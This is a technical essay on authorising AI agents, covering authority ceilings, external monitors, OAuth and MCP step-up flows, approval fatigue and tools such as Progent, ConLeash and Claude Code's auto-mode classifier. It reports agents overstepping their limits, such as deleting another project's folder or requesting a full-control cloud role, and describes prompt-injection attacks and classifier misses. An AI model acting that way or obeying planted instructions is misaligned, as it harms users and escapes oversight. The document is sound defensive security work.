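| Delegation | A new sub-agent that contacts suppliers | Give the sub-agent less authority, tied to its part of the task |
| Phase | Moving from drafting a refund request to sending it | Require an explicit step between the phases |
| Trust | Text from an invoice saved as a lasting instruction | Keep track of its source, and review it before any serious action |
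| Enforcement | A weaker sandbox, or logging switched off | Stop until someone outside the agent approves the change |

The change in the phase row is the easiest to miss. The model, tools and memory may all stay the same between drafting the request and sending it, so a system that checks only for changes in the agent would find none. But the request has no effect until it is sent, after which it is hard to take back.

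In this design, the grant includes a transition envelope, which lists the kinds of change under which it stays valid. A monitor outside the agent's control watches for changes. If a change is not on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is in G.

A separate rule limits how much authority can be active. Zhang and Zhang call the limit a ceiling, written B. It corresponds to G here, because anything beyond it needs a new grant from the user. If Qₜ is the authority that the system proposes to activate at time t, the monitor allows

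Pₜ = Qₜ ∩ G

Active authority may shrink at any time, but it may grow only under conditions that the grant sets out. For example, Ana could give the agent permission to request refunds of up to €100 and have the harness activate that permission only once the agent has matched the invoices to purchase orders. A request for €101 would still be outside G, however much the agent gets right.

No evidence gathered while the agent runs may raise that ceiling. Zhang and Zhang argue that test results, error rates and records of past success often come from the same session that would gain the extra authority, so the agent would be helping to justify its own extra authority. Even accurate evidence of skill doesn't show that an agent will resist a planted instruction. Zhang and Zhang accept letting agents earn autonomy through good performance, as long as the user has fixed the highest level in advance.

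They prove that an agent's effects can't exceed the ceiling, by a short chain:

actual effects ⊆ effects the monitor checked ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ G

The proof requires the monitor to check every protected action and never underestimate what an action will do. Sub-agents must also stay within the ceiling, and the agent must be unable to alter the monitor. A login code from a mailbox could break the first condition if the agent can type it into a website the monitor doesn't cover.

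The proof also does not cover information moving between permitted actions. Shane Mac, a chief executive quoted in Mint, had one Grok Bot agent with read-only access to his bank accounts and another linked to his company's Slack. A picture of his balances ended up in a team chat, apparently because the agent had confused groups with similar names. Reading balances and posting messages can both be in G even if the user would never allow the balances to be posted to colleagues. A set of pairs cannot express that restriction, so it must be combined with the information-flow rules described earlier.

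The transition envelope, which defines the changes a grant can survive, is the harder part to set in practice. A grant that lapses whenever any byte of the agent's state changes would lapse each time the agent saved a note. A grant tied only to the list of tools would remain valid even if the agent switched to a new model or moved from drafting to sending. Zhang and Zhang leave the choice to whoever issues the grant. They propose replaying tasks across controlled changes and counting both the harmful actions that follow and the harmless changes that interrupt work, but they haven't run this experiment.

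## Which growth in authority needs approval

Ana's agent has found an invoice that the company paid twice, and it has no permission to recover the money. The harness could ask Ana, apply a rule that the company wrote in advance, or let a second model decide. The strictest policy is to ask a person whenever an agent's authority would grow beyond its grant. Its supporters can reason as follows:

1. Consent at the start of a task covers only what the user could foresee.
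2. An escalation makes possible harms that the first grant excluded.
3. The agent's own view that it needs more can't authorise the growth, because someone may have manipulated what it read.
4. A person's decision is the best evidence of what that person wants.

Each of the four has exceptions, which determine when a harness can safely decide on an escalation without asking a human. Without those exceptions, every escalation would need a fresh human decision.

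### Limits agreed in advance

When Ana asks for a summary of forty invoices, she doesn't know that the company has paid one of them twice, so her not mentioning the recovery of payments can't count as permission. Even the foreseeable parts of a request are often vague. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) cites results for PAuth, a system that works out a task's permissions from its wording. PAuth didn't need the user's authorisation for any of 100 precisely worded tasks, but it needed it for 29 of them with their original wording.

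People can still consent to things they haven't foreseen by setting a limit. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose authority rises and falls with conditions. It trades by itself in normal markets, and a severe disruption may reduce it to making recommendations. When conditions recover, it can regain its former authority without new approval because, as in Zhang and Zhang's design, its authority can't exceed a ceiling fixed in advance.

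The same design handles stale approvals. Each change in authority gets a new version number. If the agent's authority shrinks while an approved order is waiting in a queue, the system rejects the order because its version number is out of date. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

### The same requests under two credentials

Hagverdiyev's October 2026 study measured how much harm a narrow grant can prevent. Each test gave a model an ordinary task, such as summarising a file, then showed it retrieved content with a planted instruction, such as one to delete the file. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and submitted it to four versions of the service, each starting from the same state. One accepted a broad token with no limits on actions or resources. The other three allowed only the action and resource pairs listed for the task. Two of these added further checks, one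 on who held the token and one by a separate policy program.

The study used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After reading the planted content, the models made 6,374 valid decisions, of which 2,054 fell outside the task's permissions. The service with the broad token carried out 1,649 of these, and the rest failed for other reasons. The three restricted services carried out none. Every service received the same requests, so the models were equally misled.

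As Hagverdiyev says, a correctly enforced limit should produce that zero. The number of harmful requests the narrow grant had to stop, 1,649, is more informative. Larger and newer models may make fewer such requests.

The researcher also wrote the permissions by hand, knowing what each task required, whereas a real harness would have only Ana's request. So the experiment didn't test whether a person or a model can derive the right permissions from ordinary instructions, or what should happen when a legitimate task turns out to need more. It also didn't check final answers. In a separate test on six tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark with planted instructions, the attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and none of 24 with narrow ones. But the agent completed the task in only five of the runs with broad permissions and six of those with narrow ones, too few to show that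 narrow permissions leave it as useful as before.

A list of permitted pairs also doesn't limit how often the agent may use each one. In an earlier pilot, an agent with narrow permissions made a legitimate payment twice.

The experiment supports the second premise, since widening the grant would have let those requests through. But some escalations can do little lasting harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in this mode the company's coding agent may edit files in the user's project without a check, because the user can review the edits through version control. Asking the user to approve each edit would add little protection.

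### Keeping the agent out of its own approval

An agent that requests `payments:write` may have found a real duplicate, or it may have read an invoice in which a supplier planted a false claim of one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that legitimate and malicious requests for more authority both come from a tool result that changes the agent's plan. Anything that misled the agent into making the request could also mislead it into approving the request.

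This means the agent can't be the judge, but some decisions can still be automatic. The company could let the agent recover a payment only if the accounting system, which suppliers can't edit, shows two transfers for the same invoice number. A company can let such a rule re-authorise the agent because the rule depends on a record the attacker can't change. The rule may still fail in a case its author didn't consider, such as an invoice that the company pays in two equal instalments.

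### Approval by reflex

A person who approves a prompt without reading it gives little evidence of what they want. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands that a careful user would approve too, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and partway through each session one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the study to support replacing most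 prompts with an automated check.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a much smaller survey of 16 people who use AI agents. Only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

This habit is known as approval fatigue, but the number of prompts explains only part of it. Even early in a session, about five testers in six approved the dangerous command. Reducing forty prompts to four may therefore achieve little if the four are just as easy to click through. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a worry about safety, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a plan than to a single command.

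The original argument therefore supports a weaker rule. Growth in authority beyond the grant always needs a decision that the agent can't influence. A human needs to make that decision when a mistake would have serious consequences and no rule agreed in advance covers the case.

### Forty calls, three of them outside the grant

The table compares seven policies for a hypothetical task of 40 tool calls. Three of the calls, made at different points in the task, exceed the authority granted to the agent.

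| Policy | Questions to the user | What happens to the three calls |
|---|---|---|
| One broad grant for the session | 1 | They run without a further question |
| Confirmation of every action | 40 | The user has to spot them among 37 routine calls |
| A fixed grant for the task | 1 | The harness refuses them |
| A task grant, with a question before any widening | 4 | The user decides on each one |
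| Consent to a range of files or recipients | 2 to 4 | One answer may cover several |
| A question only about the missing authority | Up to 4 | The user decides only what has changed |
| A model that decides for the user | 1 | The model allows or blocks them |

The broad session grant and the fixed task grant both require approval only once. The agent can recover the duplicate payment without Ana's knowledge under the broad grant, but under the fixed grant it can only report the duplicate, and Ana has to start another task to recover the money. The fixed grant is inconvenient but quite safe, and it may suit a company whose agents rarely need more than their first grant.

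Confirming every action gives Ana the most chances to stop the agent, but if she pays as little attention as Anthropic's testers did, she will miss most of them. The other four policies are meant to give her fewer questions or better ones.

### Progent: narrow silently, ask before widening

Progent writes the grant as rules about tools and their arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows, and let P′ be a proposed replacement. Progent applies the replacement automatically if

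A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

In that case, P′ allows nothing that P did not. Otherwise, P′ allows at least one new call, and Progent requires approval. Progent compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that can settle such logical questions exactly. An attacker may trick the model into proposing a wider policy, but can't make the solver classify it as narrower.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs listed in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages in the user's Slack, so the model proposes permission to read mail and post to Slack, which needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent restricts posting to that one recipient without asking for approval. If the agent then reads another email with a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox, permission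 to send email would also expand the agent's authority and need approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks of planted instructions, AgentDojo and ASB. Without Progent, 39.9% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 70.3% on ASB. With it, the rates were 1.0% and 3.9%, and the agents remained about as useful. On AgentDojo, 6% of policy updates needed approval, but this doesn't show how many approval requests a user would face in a typical task.

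Both attack results assume a user who approves every expansion, which was meant to represent the worst case. It is encouraging that careless approval did so little damage, but this also means the protection came mainly from the model's drafting. The first policy, without later updates, had already reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The headline results therefore don't measure how much protection a careful human decision adds.

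### ConLeash: consent to a folder or a recipient

A stored approval that covers a whole tool, like Goose's, can let an agent that searched the sales folder search every other folder too. ConLeash, which Li, Khabra and their colleagues introduced in May 2026, records the range that the user agreed to. It describes each call by where its data comes from (lᵢ), where the data goes (lₒ), whether the data is sensitive (τ), and what the call does, such as reading or deleting (E). An earlier permission φ′ covers a new call φ only if it is at least as broad in all four respects:

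φ ⊑ φ′ exactly when lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′, lₒ ⊑ lₒ′, τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊑ E′

If no permission covers the call, ConLeash lets the user choose how much to allow, such as one file or its whole folder, and saves the choice as a rule. Users can also state prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. Later approvals can't override these prohibitions, which gives users some protection against approving requests without thinking.

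Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls that a language model generated for 13 real MCP servers. ConLeash let through 98.3% of the calls that needed no new decision and caught 99.4% of those that did. They then replayed 50 real coding sessions from six developers. Of the 1,435 calls, 291 went beyond earlier consent. ConLeash detected 278 of these, while an ordinary "Always Allow" permission detected none and Claude Code's auto mode detected six.

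The comparison with auto mode uses ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether it goes beyond what the user has already accepted. The difference can still matter, as in one session where auto mode let an agent working on one project delete another project's folder, approving the deletion as an ordinary local file operation.

One call in five crossed a boundary, or nearly six crossings per session. At that rate, a 40-call task would have eight crossings instead of three. Users can reduce the number of questions by choosing wider ranges. In a study with 16 participants, earlier consent covered 41.9% of calls. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. These tests measured whether ConLeash asked at the right moments, but not whether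 agents completed their tasks.

A language model translates each call into the four categories before the exact rules apply. If the model labels a payroll file as harmless, the rules will apply to the wrong description. Translation took 4.69 seconds per call, or about three minutes for 40 calls, while the rule check took 8.2 milliseconds. Li and colleagues expect preparation and caching to remove most of the delay.

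### Authorization Closure Graph: ask only for what is missing

An approval can also become partly invalid. Suppose a user approves flights for two passengers at up to $100 each, then changes the second passenger's date, and the new fare is $120. If the harness discards every approval, it has to ask about both passengers again, but if it keeps every approval, it may book a fare the user never accepted.

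*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that records which approvals depend on which facts. When the date changes, the framework invalidates only the approvals that depended on the old date. It prompts the user to decide whether to raise the second passenger's limit and leaves the first passenger's booking alone. If the airline's own rules forbid the change, the framework blocks it without prompting the user, who can't waive those rules.

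It also asks separately about consequences that may not have been clear to the user when they gave approval. For example, a user who agrees to pay a $348 fare with a $500 non-refundable certificate loses the remaining $152, but may not have agreed to that loss.

Wang and colleagues tested the framework in September 2026 on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks with simulated customers. They ran each task with three models. Two language models judged whether the agents' actions were safe, and a person resolved disagreements. The table combines the results for the three models:

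| Method | Airline tasks completed | Airline runs with an unsafe change | Retail tasks completed | Retail runs with an unsafe change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 64.7% | 49 of 150 | 78.6% | 26 of 342 |
| Progent | 64.0% | 33 of 150 | 57.0% | 12 of 342 |
| Authorization Closure Graph | 72.7% | 6 of 150 | 79.0% | 2 of 342 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, Progent reduced unsafe changes but completed far fewer retail tasks, which qualifies Shi and colleagues' finding that it preserves usefulness. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Progent, because Wang and colleagues were testing it against their own system. Their tasks also concerned customers' wishes and company rules, while Progent's designers built it mainly to contain planted instructions.

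A second test limited how many missing approvals or facts the harness could obtain. With four allowed, asking only for what was missing led to safe completion in 91.7% of cases, compared with 25% when the harness discarded all earlier approvals. With 16 allowed, the rates were 100% and 75%. Reusing old approvals without checking them produced unsafe actions in 702 cases. Because the test used recorded actions and scripted answers, it shows how redundant questions can use up a fixed allowance but doesn't measure how many questions real users would tolerate. For the ordinary tasks, the main comparison counts the tokens agents used but not the questions they asked users.

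The method also requires developers to specify, for every tool, which facts and approvals each action depends on. If they leave one out, the framework may treat an outdated approval as current.

### Auto mode: a model decides for the user

Claude Code's auto mode interrupts users least. A second model, called the classifier, checks shell commands, requests to outside services and other actions that could do real damage. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Instructions planted in a file therefore don't reach the classifier, and the agent can't persuade it to approve a call. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide.

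In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from employees' normal work. At that rate, it would wrongly block a call in about one in seven tasks of 40 calls. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its authority, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated the user's consent as broader than it was. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't mention overwriting the shared history. The classifier was weakest at judging whether a request covers an action, which is the central question in an escalation.

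In the later study with paid testers, the classifier did better than the testers. It blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more. However, these commands were clearly dangerous, while most of the boundary crossings in Li and colleagues' sessions were ordinary operations in the wrong place. This largely explains why auto mode caught 89% in one study and 2.1% in the other.

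Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts with planted instructions, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of this result.

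Anthropic doesn't report a task-success rate for these comparisons. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users submitted about 25% more code changes. That figure measures output rather than task success, and it may partly reflect who chose to use auto mode.

In one internal case, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and the classifier stopped Claude when it tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

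### OWASP and NIST

OWASP (2025) lists "Identity & Privilege Abuse" (ASI03) third among its ten security risks for AI agents. The entry describes agents that used leaked credentials to operate far beyond their intended scope. Descope quotes the recommended defence as "short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task", with a separate identity for each agent to limit what it may do. The entry also calls for re-authorisation when privileges escalate. For a different risk, in which an attacker redirects an agent's goal, OWASP recommends human approval for actions that change the goal.

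These recommendations are consistent with granting an agent permissions for a single task and letting the harness widen them only after a new decision. They rule out using one broad token for a whole session, but they don't require confirmation of every call.

The US standards agency NIST hosts *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), the slides from a January 2026 talk. The speaker was a guest who co-leads OWASP's list, so the slides are not NIST guidance on when an agent must ask for approval again.

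### A decision table

A company can combine these policies based on how much harm a mistake would do. The table applies only to actions outside the task's grant. The harness should classify each action using rules and records that the agent can't change. Otherwise, the agent could avoid a request for approval by describing a payment as harmless.

An action counts as reversible only if someone can undo all its effects. The company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall information from a supplier's inbox. Because scale also matters, an automatic permission should limit how many times the agent can use it. In one session at Anthropic, for example, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software.

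"Sensitive" covers money, credentials, and personal or confidential data. The owner may be a colleague, a customer or the company, and can authorise someone else to decide.

| Reversible? | Sensitive? | Someone else's? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Allow it under a limit agreed in advance |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask the user, and offer a narrow range of files or recipients |
| Yes | No | Yes | Allow it if the owner's policy does; otherwise ask the owner |
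| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ask the owner, for this task only |
| No | No | No | Ask the user, and show the exact effect |
| No | Yes | No | Ask the user about this one action and its consequences |
| No | No | Yes | Ask the owner, and show the exact effect |
| No | Yes | Yes | Ask the owner about this one action, and refuse it if nobody entitled to decide is available |

Suppose the three extra calls in Ana's task would save a copy of the summary in her own archive folder, open one of Ben's invoices, and recover the duplicate payment. The harness can allow the copy without asking for approval. Ben or someone in charge of the invoices has to decide whether the agent may open Ben's invoice. Recovering the payment involves the company's money and may be hard to reverse, so the harness should ask Ana for approval only if the company has authorised her to recover payments.

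## How fresh authorisation is requested and granted

Suppose the company has authorised Ana to recover payments, and her agent asks the company's expense server, which holds both invoices and payments, to take back the duplicate. The server may refuse because the agent's token lacks the payments:write scope, or because the token has that scope but comes from a login too old to show that Ana is still there. In both cases the agent's software has to obtain a new token and try again. Developers often call both routines "step-up", although the first adds a missing scope and the second replaces an old login with a recent one.

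### Permission and presence

WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), an article from a company that sells login software, describes an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The user granted the agent the admin:write scope three hours earlier, when connecting the server. The token is still valid and its scope permits the deletion, so a server that makes only MCP's standard checks will delete the database, even if the user is no longer there.

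A login becomes weaker evidence that the user is present as time passes, even though the permissions it supports stay the same until they expire or someone withdraws them. This matters little in an ordinary web application, because the user is usually the one clicking. But an agent works unattended, so a task that pauses in the evening may resume the next morning using the previous day's login.

| | Scope step-up | Authentication step-up |
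|---|---|---|
| What the server needs to know | Whether the agent may do this | Whether the user has logged in recently, or strongly, enough |
| Reply to the refused request | 403, insufficient_scope | 401, insufficient_user_authentication |
| What the reply asks for | Named scopes | A kind of login (acr_values), a maximum age (max_age), or both |
| What the new token adds | Permissions | A newer or stronger login |

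A client should not respond to a stale login by requesting a token with more scopes. Suppose the server refuses an agent's request because Ana logged in eight hours ago. If the client then collects more scopes, the agent gains authority just when the server has reason to doubt that anyone is supervising it. The server may also refuse the new token. Bertocci and Campbell (2023) point out in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* that the login time recorded in a token doesn't change when the client renews it.

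### How the agent obtains payments:write

The July 2026 revision of MCP standardises scope step-up. Following Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, Ana's request would go like this:

1. The client, the part of the harness that talks to the server, requests the recovery with a token for files:read.
2. The server refuses and names the missing scope.
3. The client combines that scope with those it has already requested, which gives files:read and payments:write.
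4. The client opens the authorisation server's page in Ana's browser. If she agrees, it receives a new token.
5. The client repeats the original request. If the server still refuses after a few attempts, the client treats the refusal as permanent.

The refusal in the second step looks like this, in a format that comes from RFC 6750, the standard for sending OAuth tokens over the web:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
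WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope", scope="payments:write"
```

The server should list in one reply every scope the operation needs, so that Ana doesn't have to go through several consent screens for a single payment. A client acting for a user should attempt the step-up, while a background program with no user may abandon the request.

The specification does not define how the authorisation server works or what its consent page shows. If the page shows only "payments:write", Ana is agreeing to a whole class of actions and may not see which payment the agent plans to make. She may not see a page at all if her company uses MCP's optional extension for managing access centrally. According to Model Context Protocol, employees under this extension no longer authorise each service by hand. A wider token could then reflect an administrator's rule rather than a decision by Ana about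 this task.

Some servers never send the 403. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and Model Context Protocol advises against this flow for servers that use STDIO, which connects programs on the same machine. Those servers should take credentials from the environment, meaning settings the machine passes to the program. If Ana's payment tool runs locally with a key that can already move money, the harness itself has to stop the call.

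### A token that only grows

Let S be the scopes that the client has requested so far and C the scopes in the latest refusal. The client's next request is for

S′ = S ∪ C

This union keeps the agent working. If the client asked only for payments:write, it could recover the payment but would no longer be able to read the next invoice. The cost is that S never shrinks. Suppose the agent reads the invoices, recovers the duplicate and then emails the supplier:

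| Step | Scopes in the token under the union rule | Scopes with a separate token for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices | files:read | files:read |
| Recover the payment | files:read, payments:write | payments:write |
| Email the supplier | files:read, payments:write, mail:send | mail:send |

If the supplier's reply contains a planted instruction to make another payment, the token in the second column permits that payment. WorkOS notes that an agent's connection can last for days as the client renews its tokens, so a scope that Ana granted for one correction may still be active long afterwards.

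The flow also builds the union from scopes the client previously *requested*, although the stated purpose is to preserve those the user *granted*. If a client followed this literally, a scope that Ana declined on Monday would reappear on the consent page the next time the agent needed another scope. A careful client would leave declined scopes out of the union.

There are three obvious remedies: the authorisation server can issue tokens that expire within minutes, the harness can use separate tokens, or it can return to the earlier scopes after the payment goes through. MCP's authorisation flow requires none of them, and it has a step for adding scopes but no step for removing them. Bertocci and Campbell describe a case where a client is better off keeping an old token for routine calls and using a new one for a sensitive call. They observe that clients already have to make similar choices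 about scopes to follow least privilege, but they deliberately don't recommend a particular way of storing tokens.

A short access token lifetime achieves little if the client also holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential it can use to get another access token with the same scopes. OAuth lets a client ask for fewer scopes when it refreshes, but the refresh token may still be valid for the full set. Separate tokens don't help if the harness attaches the payments token whenever the agent proposes a payment. The harness has to delete that token, and any refresh token that came with it, when the approved step is over. MCP's union rule is a recommendation, so a client can do this and still follow the specification.

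### Endless loops and missing consent screens

Soormally, in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, describes what happens without the union. WunderGraph, which makes software for running APIs, built an MCP server with different scopes for different tools and tested it with an example client from MCP's official TypeScript toolkit. The client read employee records with employees:read. When it tried to update one, the server asked for employees:write, and the browser kept opening for approval.

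The toolkit had replaced the old scope with the new one instead of adding to it. The new token could write but not read, so the next read request failed, and the client then exchanged the write scope for the read scope. One line of code caused the loop, but the specification at the time contributed to it. Under that specification, servers were expected to list the scopes a client already had, whereas under RFC 6750 they list the scopes the requested resource needs. WunderGraph followed the RFC by default and added a setting for clients that couldn't accumulate scopes.

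The July revision adopts Soormally's proposal that servers describe the operation and clients keep track of the permissions they have. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* lists this as one of six changes to MCP's login rules. The retry limit would also have stopped the loop. Without a limit, each pass through the loop shows users another consent page, which trains them to approve without reading.

Other clients fail to ask for fresh authorisation at all. In February, gurudatta-stripe (2026) reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the code editor Cursor displayed the error but offered no way to grant the missing scope, so the user had to log out and go through consent again. The person who replied on the forum and offered to pass the report on had trouble finding an MCP server that used scopes this way, because the ones they used gave the agent all the permissions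 of the user's account. That is one person's experience, but step-up never occurs with such a server because no scope is missing.

WorkOS mentions reports of a third fault, in which a client with a valid refresh token never shows the user the request. Simply renewing the token returns the same scopes, so the agent would remain stuck and Ana would not know it was waiting for her.

### Asking Ana to log in again

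The standard for stale logins is Bertocci and Campbell's protocol, also known as RFC 9470. Their example is a shop whose interface demands a stronger login for expensive purchases, a judgement that the authorisation server can't make in advance because only the shop sees the price. For the expense server, the company might require a login within the past five minutes before any recovery:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
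WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication", max_age="300"
```

The client passes the limit of 300 seconds to the authorisation server, which has Ana log in again and issues a token containing auth_time, the moment she did so. The expense server accepts the token if

now − auth_time ≤ max_age

A login at 9 a.m. fails this test at 3 p.m., when it is 21,600 seconds old. Only a login in which the user responds to a prompt counts, so the client can't pass by renewing the token in the background.

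The server can also send acr_values, a list of acceptable kinds of login in order of preference, such as one that requires a hardware key. WorkOS's *RFC 9470 explained* (2026) describes acr_values as a request and max_age as a requirement. Under OpenID Connect, the login standard from which both come, an authorisation server that can't provide the stronger login may return a token that describes the weaker one. Bertocci and Campbell recommend that it return an error instead, because otherwise the client may keep getting tokens that the expense server rejects. Either way, the expense server should check the kind of login recorded in the token.

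A 401 reply that requires a fresh login can also list missing scopes, so Ana could log in and grant them in one visit to the browser. But the login shows only that she was there, not that she saw the amount or wanted the money back.

MCP had not adopted RFC 9470 by late November 2026. WorkOS reported on 1 September that MCP's list did not include the standard and that the authorisation specification used none of its terms. MCP's October draft of the next revision still had only the scope flow. Neither MCP's list of later changes nor its index of proposals contained anything on the subject.

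A server can still send the reply, but clients may not understand it. MCP also uses 401 for tokens that are missing, invalid or expired, so a client that checks only the status code may renew the token without a new login, present the same auth_time and be refused again. WorkOS thinks the protocol could add the missing terms to its existing flow fairly easily, though authorisation servers would also have to support max_age on the pages that MCP clients use.

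### Approval in a browser or on a phone

For now, an MCP server that needs a person's confirmation has to get it outside the token flow. MCP supports this through URL mode elicitation, in which the server pauses the tool call and gives the client a web address. The client shows Ana the full address and, with her consent, opens it in a browser that the client can't inspect. She logs in and makes her decision on the company's own page.

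The July revision removed the message that told the client the user had finished. According to Model Context Protocol, the client now sends the original request again, and the server recognises it by an identifier it placed in the returned working data. The server must protect that identifier from alteration, just as it must protect the file names in the earlier deletion example.

The specification warns of an attack in which one user starts a request and tricks another into opening the link. If Ben did this to Ana, she might complete the login believing the request was hers, and Ben's session would receive the result. The server therefore has to compare the user in the verified token with the user logged in to the browser. The specification also forbids servers to use elicitation in place of MCP's own authorisation. WorkOS reads this as leaving room for a confirmation from someone already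 authorised, but says the boundary isn't spelled out.

OpenID's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA, does not use the link. The harness sends the authorisation server a request that identifies Ana, and the server sends a prompt to her phone. She logs in and approves there while the harness waits. The server then issues a token. The request can include a short message for both devices to display, which helps Ana match the prompt to the task.

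Sending the approval prompt to the user's phone through CIBA suits an agent that runs while she is away from her desk, and it keeps the decision off a computer that the agent may control. However, the prompt can arrive when she isn't expecting it, and if the agent keeps asking, she may eventually approve just to stop the notifications. CIBA also changes only how the request reaches her, so if the harness asks for `payments:write`, her approval still produces a token for payments in general.

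### A permission for one payment

OAuth has a finer instrument than scopes. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, define a parameter called authorization_details, which carries structured data about what the client wants to do. For Ana's correction it might contain:

```
{
  "type": "payment_recovery",
  "payment": "12",
  "amount": "20.00",
  "currency": "EUR"
}
```

The authorisation server can show these details to Ana and put them in the token, and the expense server can compare them with the request. The token now grants only the pair (recover, payment 12), whereas payments:write covers every payment in the system. The company has to define the fields itself, and its server has to enforce them. The details also don't limit how many times the agent may use the token, so a server that checks only the amount would let it recover €20 twice.

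MCP doesn't yet include this mechanism. The charter of its authorisation group, published in June (Model Context Protocol, 2026), lists RFC 9396 and scopes for individual tools as active topics. Servers also have no settled way to reply that particular details are missing. Lombardo (2025) proposed a general challenge that could name them, but it was an individual draft due to expire on 1 January 2026.

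A company can instead decide whether to allow each call as it arrives. In a profile for MCP from the OpenID Foundation (2026), the server, or a gateway in front of it, requests a decision from a separate policy service. The service needs information about the agent, the user, the resource and the circumstances of the call, which is more than OAuth supplies. The decision can reflect Ana's current permissions, even if her token was issued before they changed. This adds a check to every call, and the system still needs a way to reach Ana when the policy requires a human decision.

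### Authority for a sub-agent

Sometimes the agent that needs the authority isn't the one Ana is talking to. If the expense agent asks a payments agent to recover the money, the simplest arrangement is for the expense agent to pass on its own token. The payments agent can then do everything the expense agent could, and the server can't tell the two agents apart. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules out one form of this by requiring servers to accept only tokens issued for them and forbidding them to pass on any others.

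Token exchange, which RFC 8693 defines, is the usual alternative. The expense agent presents its token to the authorisation server and asks for a different one, limited to the payments server and the scope needed there. The new token can name Ana as the user and the payments agent as the party acting for her. Let G be the expense agent's grant and G′ the payments agent's. The exchange should maintain

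G′ ⊆ G

The format alone doesn't guarantee this, because the authorisation server's policy determines what the server issues. If the payments agent needs something outside G, it needs a fresh decision, just as the expense agent would. Otherwise an agent could widen its own authority by delegating to another agent.

MCP already uses token exchange to connect employees to services. In the company-managed flow that Model Context Protocol's *CrossAppAccessProvider* implements, the client exchanges proof of an employee's login for a grant, then uses the grant to obtain a token for the MCP server. This exchange doesn't by itself narrow what a sub-agent may do.

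### What an approval has to contain

Ana's approval and the payment happen at different moments, and the agent is active in between. It may read another hostile invoice, make a mistake or repeat a call that timed out. The approval therefore has to fix everything that could change the meaning of her decision after she makes it, which leads to a record like

approval = (user, H(operation, arguments), expiry, used or unused)

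H is a hash function, as in the prefix cache, so changing any argument changes the result. When the agent presents the approval's identifier, the server identifies the user from the verified token, recomputes the hash from the current request, and checks that the approval is unexpired and unused. WorkOS recommends these limits, and also recommends requiring a fresh login and storing its time in the record.

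| Missing limit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Verified user | Ben, who may not recover payments, approves the request, or tricks Ana into approving his |
| Exact operation and arguments | Ana approves a €20 refund, and the agent spends the approval on one of €2,000 |
| Time limit | The supplier returns the money on Tuesday, and the agent uses Monday's approval to take it again on Friday |
| Single use | The agent uses the approval for €20 a hundred times and takes €2,000 |
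| Fresh login | Somebody at Ana's unlocked laptop approves for her |

The hash protects only the values that go into it. If the arguments say "refund invoice 12" and the server looks up the amount later, someone can change the invoice from €20 to €2,000 without changing the hash. Before it asks Ana, the server should look up the amount, currency and receiving account and include them in the hash. It also has to write the arguments in a fixed order and format, or a harmless rearrangement will look like a different request.

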